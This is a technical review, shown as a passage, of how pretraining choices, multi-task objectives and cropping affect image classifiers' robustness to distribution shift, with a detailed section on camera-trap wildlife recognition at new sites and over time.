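Tendle and Hasan conclude that self-supervised features generalise slightly better to this unfamiliar domain. But the best self-supervised network beat the supervised one by only a point, and SimCLR did worse than the supervised one. Starting from random weights worked about as well as any of them, so with this many labelled pictures the main benefit of pretraining was faster training. The test pictures came from the same camera-trap project as the training pictures, and the study does not report accuracy at new cameras.

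### Images alone or images with captions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, made a similar comparison between DINO and CLIP. The original CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images as the original DINO, so any difference between the two models could come from the data. The researchers therefore trained both methods from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same transformer, for 20 epochs, and gave captions only to CLIP. They then trained linear heads on the frozen backbones.

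| Test set | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 80.7 |

Accuracy fell about equally from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, by 12.8 points for CLIP and 12.9 for DINO. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, it fell by 7.9 points for CLIP and 6.1 for DINO. For the original models, CLIP had the smaller drop, 6.1 points compared with 8.8 for DINO. These results agree with the earlier finding by Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its images, not its captions.

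The test is weak, though, because ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1 closely imitate the original datasets, and pretraining of any kind adds little effective robustness on such shifts. Sketches or paintings would have been more informative, particularly because Liu and colleagues found that DINO's features respond more to colour and style, while CLIP's respond more to the type of object.

Captions made a much larger difference to fine distinctions, adding 20.6 points on car models and 9.3 on bird species. This may be because people often name the car model or bird species when they describe a picture. DINO did better on flowers, however. For an ecologist who needs to tell similar species apart, the difference in ordinary accuracy could matter more than any difference in robustness between the two methods.

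### What the released models add

When the data and network are the same, self-supervised pretraining is not consistently more accurate than supervised pretraining under natural shifts. Its features can still preserve information that supervised training on a biased dataset would discard. Much of the appeal of the released self-supervised models must therefore come from their scale, which is easier to reach without labeling images. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, and DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion, more than a thousand times as many as ImageNet has.

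DINOv2 assembled its unlabelled training set by searching for web images that resembled those in existing labelled collections, including ImageNet. Human choices about which objects to collect therefore influenced the data, even though the loss used no labels. This selection partly explains the model's high accuracy on ImageNet-like tests. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of self-supervised training on ImageNet itself, since people had already chosen its photographs to represent particular classes.

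Industrial inspection is a harder test of such a model because its images look little like those on the web. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière et al., 2026) compared two versions of ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network. One was pretrained with supervision on ImageNet, and the other was trained to imitate a large DINOv3 transformer. The scores below, out of 100, measure how accurately each version finds and outlines defects or aircraft.

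| Dataset | ImageNet labels, frozen | DINOv3, frozen | ImageNet labels, fine-tuned | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 62.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Rubber rings | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Aircraft in aerial images | 72.9 | 70.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| X-rays of metal castings | 21.3 | 7.9 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

With a frozen backbone, DINOv3 was slightly ahead on steel and behind on everything else. After fine-tuning, it led on all three sets of ordinary images, by 1.0 to 2.3 points. The study's text gives a gain of more than 10 points for steel and rubber, but the scores in its table don't support that. The lead is consistent, but it isn't firmly established because each result comes from a single training run and the rubber-ring test set has only 39 images.

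On X-rays, DINOv3 did worse than ImageNet pretraining both ways, despite being pretrained on a thousand times as many images. Gharbage and colleagues attribute this to the difference between X-rays and web photographs. But ImageNet also consists of ordinary photographs, so this difference alone cannot explain why its features transferred better. Copying a transformer into a convolutional network may have lost some useful information, or the shared training settings may have suited one starting point better than the other.

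### Learning from unlabelled camera-trap frames

Self-supervision can also use unlabelled images from the place where a model will work. *Wildlife Target Re-Identification Using Self-supervised Learning in Non-Urban Settings* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2025) applies this to re-identification, the task of recognising individual animals. The method detects animals in successive camera-trap frames and pairs detections whose outlines overlap enough to suggest the same individual. Training then treats each pair as two views of one image. Natural changes between frames, such as an animal turning its head or stepping into shade, are more realistic than artificial colour changes.

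One study trained small transformers with self-supervised methods on image pairs from two private safari parks in South Africa, and compared them with transformers of the same size trained on labelled wildlife collections. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 if the model always ranks every picture of the right individual above all the others. On new individuals of species in the labelled collections, the self-supervised method DINO averaged 40 and the best supervised method 36. On eight further datasets that neither group of models had trained on, SimCLR, also self-supervised, averaged 25 and the best supervised method 16. BioCLIP, a species-recognition model about 27 times larger, averaged 24.

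The two groups of models trained on different pictures, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of labels. Camera-trap footage may be better training material for this task than the labelled collections. The self-supervised features were also too specialised in telling individual animals apart to be a good starting point for classifying species. A linear classifier on the best self-supervised backbone identified only 9.7% of iNat2021's pictures correctly, compared with 68.8% for BioCLIP.

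Frame pairs are also limited for use at new sites because both frames come from one camera and usually show the same surroundings. They can teach a backbone to ignore an animal's pose but do little to teach it to ignore the location. Cropping to the animal removes much, but not all, of the background. Muthivhi and van Zyl mapped which parts of uncropped pictures the models used and found that BYOL and DINO relied more on the background as the animals got farther from the camera.

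## Training on several tasks at once

Most of the backbones compared so far learned from a single objective. Training on one objective favors only the features that help with it, so a backbone trained on several at once might keep more of the information that matters under distribution shift.

### One backbone, several losses

With K tasks, training minimises

**λ₁L₁(v₁, B) + λ₂L₂(v₂, B) + … + λ_K L_K(v_K, B),**

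where B stands for the backbone's weights, v_k is the head for task k, L_k is that task's loss, and the engineer chooses the multipliers λ. Each head learns only from its own loss. The backbone's gradient is the weighted sum of the gradients from all the tasks. After training, the engineer can discard the extra heads, so the finished classifier runs no more slowly.

In multi-task pretraining, the sum contains only general-purpose tasks. When the engineer then adapts the model to the target task, the general-purpose tasks affect the model only through its starting weights.

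In auxiliary training, the target task's loss is one term of the summed loss. The other tasks' losses also influence the backbone while it learns the target task, much as penalties on moving away from a pretrained model do. The multipliers on the other tasks' losses therefore directly affect target accuracy.

### The task-diversity bound

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analyse multi-task pretraining followed by feature extraction. Pretraining fits one backbone and t heads to t tasks with n examples each. A new head then learns the target task from m examples. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the resulting error exceeds that of the ideal model by at most

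**(1/ν) × √[(C_B + t × C_v) / (n × t)] + √(C_v / m).**

C_B and C_v measure the complexity of the backbone and of one head, and ν measures how well the pretraining tasks cover the features. The left-hand term is the error from learning the backbone. All n × t pretraining examples help determine the backbone, but each pretraining head has only its own n examples. The right-hand term is the error from learning the new head, which depends only on the target examples.

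Suppose that C_B = 10,000 and C_v = 10, and that there are 100 pretraining tasks with 10,000 examples each and 1,000 target examples. With ν = 1, the two terms are each about 0.10. Learning the target task alone would give √(10,010 / 1,000), or about 3.2. These numbers are useful only for comparison, because the formula leaves out the constants. If the pretraining tasks cover the features poorly and ν is 0.1, the backbone term rises to about 1.05, and more target examples do not reduce it.

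For linear heads, ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA / t, where each row of A is the ideal head for one pretraining task. With two features and two tasks, if one task uses only the first feature and the other only the second, the heads are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the eigenvalue is 0.5. If the heads are instead (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), the eigenvalue is about 0.01 and the backbone term is 50 times larger. Neither task then depends much on the second feature, so the backbone can get that feature wrong with little increase in pretraining loss, and a target task that needs it will fail.

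The bound does not cover a shift after transfer, because it assumes that the inputs for every task, including the target task, come from the same distribution, and it measures error on that distribution. A set of tasks could cover every useful feature of daytime pictures without determining how the backbone handles night pictures. An earlier general bound by Maurer and colleagues improved only with the number of tasks, however many examples each task had. Tripuraneni and colleagues obtained their faster rate partly by assuming that all tasks share an input distribution, and a distribution shift breaks that assumption. They also leave fine-tuning to future work. Their theorem is therefore a reason to expect good ID accuracy from few target labels, but any claim about robustness has to rest on experiments.

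### Predicting rotations while learning to classify

One simple auxiliary task is to predict which way up a picture is. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the loss

**classification loss + 0.5 × rotation loss.**

For the rotation loss, the program turns each image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and a separate head predicts the angle. The idea is that a classifier can recognise a zebra by its stripes alone, but it needs the animal's shape to tell whether the picture is upside down.

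Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 94.7% to 95.5%. Across 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, it rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. The gains were largest for Gaussian noise (11.6 points) and glass blur (11.4 points). Accuracy fell only for JPEG compression, and the loss was small.

The gain under corruption looks larger than the gain in ordinary accuracy would explain. To account for it, a baseline trend between ordinary and corrupted accuracy would need a slope of about 1.8 on the probit scale, but Hendrycks and colleagues compared two training methods and did not fit such a trend. Unlike the ordinary backbone, the one with the rotation head also processed rotated copies of every image, so part of the benefit may come from the extra views rather than from predicting the angle.

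The same auxiliary loss helped when some training labels were wrong, since the correct rotation doesn't depend on the class label. Here the researchers first trained on rotations alone for 100 epochs and then on both losses for 40. The error on CIFAR-10, averaged over noise levels from none to completely random labels, fell from 27.4% to 21.8%. But when no labels were wrong, the error was 1.3 points higher than with normal training.

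Boonlia, Dam and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving Self-supervised Learning for Out-of-distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier* that a network's accuracy at predicting rotations is strongly related to its classification accuracy on shifted data. They added another classification head to improve the rotation head. The relationship can't hold for every kind of image, because rotation prediction needs images with a right way up, which most satellite images lack.

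### Several self-supervised tasks before fine-tuning

In *Improving out-of-distribution generalization via multi-task self-supervised pretraining*, Albuquerque, Naik and colleagues (2020) pretrained AlexNets on combinations of three tasks, using ImageNet's images without their labels. The tasks were predicting an image's rotation, predicting which group of similar images it belongs to (DeepCluster), and a new task, reconstructing the output of Gabor filters, which pick out edges in set directions. They then fine-tuned each network on three of the four domains in PACS or VLCS and tested it on the fourth. The PACS domains are different styles of image, and the VLCS domains are different collections of photographs.

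| Pretraining | PACS, average (%) | PACS, sketches only (%) | VLCS, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 53.5 | 59.9 |
| Rotation | 66.0 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Gabor | 59.9 | 55.6 | 62.7 |
| DeepCluster | 60.3 | 44.2 | 68.2 |
| Rotation and Gabor together | 66.1 | 60.5 | 67.7 |
| DeepCluster, then rotation | 68.1 | 60.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepCluster, then rotation and Gabor | 69.3 | 63.9 | 67.7 |
| Supervised, with ImageNet's labels | 67.3 | 55.6 | 70.7 |

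Using all three tasks gave the best average on PACS, 3.3 points above rotation alone and 2 points above supervised pretraining. The advantage over supervised pretraining came mostly from sketches, where rotation alone did almost as well as the full combination. On VLCS, supervised pretraining had the best average, and the full combination did slightly worse than DeepCluster alone.

These results are weak evidence for training on several tasks at once. The combinations with DeepCluster were trained on the tasks in sequence, starting from a network that DeepCluster's developers had already trained, so they had more training than the rotation network. Their first layers were also wider. Rotation and Gabor were the only pair trained together from the start, and adding Gabor to rotation raised each average by only about 0.1 points. The researchers also reported each network's best accuracy on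 the unseen domain during fine-tuning. An engineer without labels from that domain couldn't choose when to stop this way.

The rotation scores also suggest that rotation accuracy is not a good general guide to robustness. The network trained on rotation alone predicted 90.2% of rotations correctly, while the one that began with DeepCluster predicted 72.7%. But the network that began with DeepCluster had the higher average on both PACS and VLCS.

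### Learning from rare counterexamples

The clearest evidence about how auxiliary tasks help comes from language models. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studies two tasks whose training data contain a misleading shortcut.

In the MNLI dataset, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence usually does follow if the two share most of their words. The HANS test set breaks this pattern with pairs such as "The doctor who phoned the lawyer left" and "The lawyer left", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. In the QQP dataset, a model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and they usually do if they contain the same words. The PAWS test set contains pairs with the same words but different meanings.

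Tu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on each task alone, and then on each task together with several related datasets. Each dataset had its own linear head, and every loss had a weight of 1.

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT, pretrained | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, pretrained, several tasks | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 |
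| RoBERTa, pretrained | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained, several tasks | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 |

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. Training on several tasks hardly changed ordinary accuracy, but it raised accuracy on PAWS by more than 9 points for both models. It improved accuracy on HANS only for BERT. BERT still got fewer than half of the PAWS pairs right after this training.

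The gain depended on a few counterexamples in the target task's own training data. QQP has about 364,000 training pairs, but only 247 of them contain sentences with the same words and different meanings. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of these, the PAWS accuracy of the multi-task BERT fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% of ordinary fine-tuning. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%, as did removing 727 similar counterexamples from MNLI, an auxiliary dataset. The auxiliary tasks thus helped BERT learn more from the target task's counterexamples rather than replacing them.

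Pretraining worked similarly. When the researchers removed the MNLI pairs that contradicted the shortcut, most pretrained models' accuracy on HANS fell close to chance. Tu and colleagues conclude that neither pretraining nor multi-task training lets a model handle a pattern that has no training examples. The conflict with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' extrapolation rule is partly a matter of definition, because they count learning from very rare examples as extrapolation.

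The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but on PAWS it rose slowly to around 90% with nearly 12,000 pairs. BERT's ordinary accuracy levelled off after about three epochs of fine-tuning, while its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth, so an engineer who stops when ordinary accuracy levels off may lose much of the benefit.

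### Recent models with several pretraining objectives

Several recent image models combine objectives that researchers once used separately. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-text model from Google DeepMind trained with four kinds of loss. The main loss trains the model to classify every pairing of an image and a text in the batch as matching or not. A second, equally weighted loss trains a decoder to write captions and to connect phrases with regions of the image. For the last 20% of training, the developers add self-distillation, as in DINO, and train the model to predict the features of hidden patches, as in DINOv2.

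The original SigLIP used only the matching loss. For the large version at 256 × 256 pixels, SigLIP 2 raised zero-shot accuracy from 80.5% to 82.5% on ImageNet, from 74.2% to 76.8% on ImageNet-V2 and from 77.9% to 83.0% on ObjectNet. Between the base and large versions of the original SigLIP, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.7 on ObjectNet. At that rate, SigLIP 2 would have gained 3.5 points on ObjectNet, but it gained 5.1. The new losses may not explain the difference, because SigLIP 2 was also trained on a new mixture of data, which included non-English web pages and was filtered to reduce social bias.

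A cleaner test adds a loss while keeping the data the same. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with CLIP and measured how often an ImageNet picture had the same class as its nearest neighbours in feature space. CLIP alone scored 73.5%. Adding a loss for predicting the features of hidden patches raised this to 77.2%, and applying that loss to the visible patches as well raised it to 78.7%. The added loss improved the features, but none of the tests used ImageNet's shifted variants.

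Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation*, come closest to a matched test of robustness. They trained three versions of one network design. One learned to match images with text, as CLIP does, another to generate the hidden parts of an image from its caption, and the third to do both. They trained each version for 49 epochs on the same 11.3 million captioned images, then fine-tuned its backbone on ImageNet.

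| Pretraining objective | ImageNet (%) | V2 (%) | R (%) | Sketch (%) | A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 80.3 | 68.9 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 20.2 | 37.6 |
| Matching only | 81.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 40.8 | 24.3 | 37.8 |
| Both | 82.7 | 71.7 | 55.3 | 42.0 | 32.8 | 41.3 |

The joint model was the most accurate on every test set. Li and colleagues treat its large gain on ImageNet-A as a sign of better generalization. But accuracy on that set tends to rise by at least eight points for each point gained on ImageNet, so the joint model's 1.6-point lead on ImageNet could account for the whole 8.5-point gain. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the joint model gained slightly less than on ImageNet. Only the gains on ImageNet-V2 (2.4 points) and ObjectNet (3.5 points) might be more than the ImageNet gain would predict, and this is hard to tell without a baseline trend for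 these models.

They also tested the models on images with parts missing. No matter how much was missing, the joint model had higher zero-shot accuracy than a matching-only model trained with the same schedule of hidden patches. This is better evidence that the generative objective itself helped, though it covers only one artificial shift.

### When tasks interfere

Two tasks interfere when a change to the backbone that helps one harms the other. Suppose the gradient with respect to two of the backbone's weights is (1, 0) for the target loss and (−1, 1) for an auxiliary loss. If the auxiliary loss is multiplied by 0.75, the combined gradient is (0.25, 0.75), and a small step against it lowers both losses. If the multiplier is 2, the combined gradient is (−1, 2), and a small step against it lowers the auxiliary loss but raises the target loss. The best multiplier changes during training as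 the gradients change.

Li and colleagues encountered an extreme case when they trained a model both to match images with captions and to generate images. Matching works best when most of the image is visible, but learning to generate images requires hiding most of it. With most of each image hidden throughout training, a linear classifier on the model's frozen features labeled only 4.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.6% for matching alone.

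They solved the problem by hiding little of each image at first and gradually more, while still varying the amount from image to image. This raised accuracy to 72.5%. The same schedule without the generative loss gave 70.8%, so the schedule alone does not explain the improvement. Running the schedule in reverse gave 73.1% but noticeably worse generated images.

Tschannen and colleagues also took steps to limit interference. They applied SigLIP 2's self-supervised losses to separate, altered copies of the images, so that the alterations would not weaken the link between images and text. They also weighted those losses differently in models of different sizes.

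Adding training objectives does not always improve accuracy under distribution shift. *Recursive CLIP* (2026) compares losses for training a student model to imitate CLIP, with the same data and training budget for each run. A standard network trained only to match CLIP's intermediate activations scored 47.5% on ImageNet-R, while one trained with the full combination of losses scored 46.9%. For a network that reuses the same layers, the corresponding scores were 17.0% and 33.2%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small difference could be chance, but the large one suggests that the best combination of losses depends on the network.

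### Extra objectives or extra data

A second task often brings its own dataset, so a gain from multi-task training may come only from the extra data. Tu and colleagues added about 970,000 sentence pairs to MNLI's 393,000. Leaving out SNLI, their largest auxiliary dataset, which has the same task as MNLI, lowered BERT's accuracy on HANS by only 1.3 points. Leaving out QQP, a smaller dataset with a different task, lowered it by 5.0 points. This suggests that the kind of task mattered as well as the amount of data, but results varied by several points between runs. Even when two objectives use the same images, the second can add altered copies of those images and extra computation that a single-objective model doesn't get.

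Few experiments keep data and computation fixed, vary the number of objectives and test on natural shifts. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) is a good starting point. It trained the same image network with four pretraining objectives, including image-text matching, captioning and self-supervision on the images alone, using the same images and amount of computation for each, and compared the results on ImageNet.

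The missing experiment would add networks trained on two or more of these objectives at once, still with the same images and total computation. Researchers would choose the multipliers using ordinary held-out images, repeat each run several times, adapt every backbone both frozen and fine-tuned, and test the resulting classifiers on new styles, places and cameras. Training networks of several sizes would give a trend line for each single objective, showing whether the jointly trained networks lie above those lines or only further along them.

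## Wildlife cameras in new places and over time

Camera traps combine difficulties that most of the experiments above examined one at a time. Each camera stays in one place and photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, so a network can learn the background along with the animals. Some species also occur at only a few sites. In a set of Canadian pictures described below, Canada geese appeared only at certain cameras, so a network could predict "goose" from the scenery there. At a new camera, that shortcut fails and the scenery is unfamiliar. Pretraining can help with unfamiliar scenery, but the experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest it does little to remove a shortcut.

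The pictures themselves are also hard to classify. Beery and colleagues list six common problems: poor light, motion blur (mostly at night), animals that are small or far away, animals partly hidden by bushes or rocks, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body is in view. Many cameras use infrared at night, so their night pictures have no colour. Biologists who cannot identify an animal in one frame look at the frames before and after it, but a classifier usually gets each frame alone. *Is conservation AI ready?* points out that a classifier with a fixed list of species and no "unknown" option may assign an unlisted animal to the most similar species on its list.

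### Known and new sites

Beery and colleagues studied 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They took an Inception-v3 network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on 13,553 pictures from ten of the cameras, and tested it on those ten and on nine others. They used the last camera to decide when to stop training. As mentioned earlier, the error rate was 19.06% at the known cameras and 41.04% at the new ones. Including empty pictures hardly changed the result (20.83% and 41.08%). Judging whole sequences instead of single pictures did not close the gap, even when a sequence counted as correct if the network got any one of its frames right. The error was then 14.92% at known cameras and 28.69% at new ones.

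They also plotted each species' error against its number of training pictures. According to the fitted lines, a species with 500 training pictures had about the same error at known cameras as a species with 10,000 had at new ones. This factor of 20 is rough, because the lines fit the data loosely (the average R² was 0.26) and the comparison is between different species, not the same species with more pictures.

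*Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) used 47,279 images from 36 sites in Alberta. Canada's parks agency supplied the images, which staff had sorted into 55 classes of animal and human activity. The researchers started six networks from ImageNet weights and trained each in two ways. To test on known sites, they held back a random tenth of the images. They held back a fifth of the cameras to test on new sites, and repeated this five times with different cameras.

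| Network | Accuracy at known sites (%) | Accuracy at new sites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 95.6 | 68.7 |
| Xception | 95.4 | 68.5 |
| InceptionV3 | 94.0 | 65.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.1 | 64.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 92.9 | 63.5 |
| NASNetMobile | 91.0 | 63.7 |
| All six voting together | 95.9 | 71.2 |

All six networks lost between 26.9 and 29.4 points, so the choice of network made little difference. MobileNetV2, which is small enough to run on a phone, lost only about two points more than the best network.

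The scores for known sites are probably too high. The cameras took five pictures, one second apart, each time something triggered them, and the random split separated pictures from the same burst. With a tenth of the pictures held out for testing, each test picture has a 99.99% chance of having at least one other picture from its burst in the training set. Beery and colleagues avoided this problem by training and testing on pictures from different days. Some of the drop at new sites also comes from species that were rare in the training set because they lived mainly near the held-out cameras. The drop of 27 points therefore overstates the effect of a new background alone. The experiment also didn't include networks trained from scratch for comparison.

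Training on more sites may help. Schneider and colleagues cite a network that Tabak and colleagues trained on 3.7 million North American pictures. It scored 81.8% at a site it had not trained on. Schneider and colleagues attribute the higher score to the greater number of backgrounds, though the test covered only one new site and four species. Whytock and colleagues ran a broader test in Gabon, using pictures from 227 independent camera stations. Their classifier got 90% of these right, according to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026).

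Developers still often release models without testing them at new sites. Fergus and colleagues report a mean average precision of 0.984 out of 1 for their detector of British wildlife, but their test pictures came from the same pool of sites as the training pictures. They leave testing at new sites to future work.

### Finding the animal before naming it

Many camera-trap systems now work in two stages. A detector draws a box around each animal, and a classifier then identifies the species from the cropped picture. The usual detector is MegaDetector, trained on millions of pictures from many projects. It labels objects only as "animal", "person" or "vehicle", so it does not have to identify local species. According to *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a systematic review, such pipelines began to enter routine use in 2018 and 2019.

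The design relies on finding an animal transferring better to new places than identifying it does. Beery and colleagues trained two detectors pretrained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. The detectors' mean average precision was about 77 out of 100 at known cameras and 71 at new ones. Using only the most confident detection in each sequence raised both scores to about 85.

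Cropping also reduces how much background the classifier processes. Beery and colleagues tested this with hand-drawn boxes. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, Vyskočil and Picek (2024) used MegaDetector's boxes on the same collection. They also tried removing the remaining background with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects. Their figures below are averages over three transformers.

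| Study and input | Known cameras (%) | New cameras (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues, whole pictures | 80.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Beery and colleagues, crops | 91.9 | 80.4 | 11.4 |
| Vyskočil and Picek, whole pictures | 84.6 | 55.9 | 28.7 |
| Vyskočil and Picek, crops | 89.0 | 75.7 | 13.3 |
| Vyskočil and Picek, crops without background | 87.3 | 73.5 | 13.8 |

Cropping halved the gap between known and new cameras in both studies. In the later study, it raised accuracy by 4 points at known cameras and by 20 at new ones. Cropping also enlarges the animal, but the extra detail should help at known cameras too, so much of the benefit probably comes from removing background.

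The gap narrows partly because both scores are closer to 100%. On the probit scale, which corrects for this, it shrank by about a sixth in the first study and two-fifths in the second. The second figure is less certain because Vyskočil and Picek used the collection's validation pictures, and those from "new cameras" all come from the single camera that Beery and colleagues had set aside. MegaDetector may also have trained on some of these pictures. Cropping raised overall accuracy by about 10 points on the study's two public collections but by only 5 on a private European one, and the researchers suspect this is because MegaDetector had not trained on the European pictures. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports that crops raised macro F1 by about 25% in a separate large comparison.

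Removing the rest of the background did not narrow the gap further. This suggests the remaining errors at the new camera have other causes, such as lighting, viewpoint and the local mix of species. However, Segment Anything often failed on infrared pictures and small animals, so it may also have removed parts of the animal.

A two-stage system also depends on the detector to find every animal. When Vyskočil and Picek counted every picture without a detection as empty, accuracy was only about 50%. Sending those pictures to a second classifier, trained on whole images, raised accuracy to between 67% and 68%.

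The same researchers tried a form of feature extraction that needs no classifier training. They stored the features that a frozen DINOv2 backbone produced for the labelled pictures, then identified each new picture by finding the stored features most similar to its own. The results were 1.0% lower than with trained classifiers on the American collection and 4.7% lower on the European one. Frozen features from a strong backbone can therefore provide much of what is needed to identify an animal once the system has found it.

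### The same camera over time

A camera's surroundings change even when the camera does not move. Beery and colleagues found that training on pictures taken before a certain date and testing on later ones made the task harder, because the vegetation and the mix of animals changed with the seasons. They alternated training and test days to remove this effect. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called StreamTrap to study this effect in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*.

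StreamTrap covers 546 cameras from 17 public datasets, each with more than 1,000 usable pictures over at least six months. The researchers divided each camera's pictures into 30-day periods, merging periods with fewer than 200 pictures into their neighbours. They cropped the animals with MegaDetector, enlarging each box by 50% to keep some background. From each period they set aside a test set with equal numbers of each species. A model may train on the labelled pictures from all periods so far and is then tested on the next one. The score is balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over species), averaged over periods.

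Every model starts from BioCLIP 2, an image-text model trained on biological pictures that can name more than 800,000 species. Given a list of the species expected at each camera but no training on the site, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3%, while ordinary CLIP averaged 72.3%. BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on the site's own pictures at 20 cameras chosen to cover the full range of zero-shot accuracy. The table divides the cameras into the ten where BioCLIP 2 did best and the ten where it did worst.

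| Model | Ten easier cameras (%) | Ten harder cameras (%) | All 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without adaptation | 85.9 | 65.8 | 75.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning on all past data | 55.2 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| LoRA and a balanced loss on all past data | 85.9 | 78.5 | 82.2 |
| LoRA and a balanced loss on data from every period | 91.7 | 89.2 | 90.4 |

At all 20 cameras, plain fine-tuning did worse than no adaptation. At one of them, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The recommended method, which combines low-rank updates (LoRA) with a loss that corrects for unequal numbers of pictures, beat the unadapted model at 15 of the 20. All of its average gain came from the harder cameras. At a site where BioCLIP 2 already does well, labelling pictures for a careful update may bring no benefit. The last row is a reference point that no one could reach in practice, because its training set includes pictures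 from the future.

### Why plain fine-tuning failed

Jeon and colleagues identify two causes. One is that most of the pictures at a camera show only a few species. The two commonest species account for about 71% of the pictures at an average camera. They have some 4,500 pictures between them, compared with 49 for the two rarest. The other cause is change over time. To measure changes in the mix of species over n periods, the researchers use

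**(1 / (n − 1)) × Σⱼ Σ_c |pⱼ(c) − pⱼ₊₁(c)|,**

where pⱼ(c) is the share of period j's pictures that show species c. If deer fall from 80% to 50% of the pictures and foxes rise from 20% to 50%, that step contributes 0.6. The highest possible value is 2. Two cameras that the researchers use as examples have values of 0.12 and 0.77. The measure does not include changes in the background, such as growing vegetation or snow.

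To test fine-tuning without the change over time, the researchers trained on pictures from every period and tested on held-back pictures from the same periods. Plain fine-tuning still did worse than no adaptation at 214 of the 546 cameras, so change over time is not the only cause. It probably matters a great deal, though, since plain fine-tuning on past data alone failed at every camera tested. The two experiments differ in both the amount and the timing of training data, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from each.

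The imbalance also lowers the score more because balanced accuracy, like macro F1, counts rare species as much as common ones. Plain fine-tuning might look less harmful to an ecologist who only wants to sort pictures quickly.

The loss function in the recommended method, balanced softmax, addresses the imbalance directly. For a picture of species y, it is

**−log [ n_y exp(s_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(s_c) ],**

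where s_c is the model's score for species c and n_c is the number of training pictures of that species. Suppose there are 900 pictures of deer and 100 of foxes, and the model gives both species the same score for a picture of a fox. Ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.69. Balanced softmax gives 2.30, and the loss falls to 0.69 only when the fox's score is 2.2 higher than the deer's. In use, the model picks the highest score without the counts, so it no longer favours deer merely because they were common in training.

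In a test on 20 cameras with training data from every period, neither part of the method, LoRA or the balanced loss, helped much alone. Plain fine-tuning scored 85.9%, LoRA with the ordinary loss 86.0%, and full fine-tuning with the balanced loss 85.1%. LoRA with the balanced loss scored 90.3%. One possible reason is that the balanced loss gives great weight to a few rare pictures, which a fully trainable network can memorise, while LoRA limits how far the network can change to fit them.

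The method still did worse than no adaptation at 72 of the 546 cameras, even with training data from every period. At 16 of these the drop was between 5 and 10 points, which the researchers attribute mainly to poor pictures. At six it exceeded 10 points because of a large distribution shift between the training and test pictures. In one example, a camera's training pictures were mostly taken during the day and its test pictures mostly at night.

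### Corrections after training, and when to update

Jeon and colleagues tested three ways to improve an updated model without further training. Logit calibration adds a constant to the scores of species that were absent or rare in the latest training data, since fine-tuning tends to lower those scores. Weight interpolation averages the updated weights with those of BioCLIP 2, as in WiSE-FT. The third method reuses whichever earlier model best suits the next period, because next spring may resemble last spring more than it resembles the winter in between.

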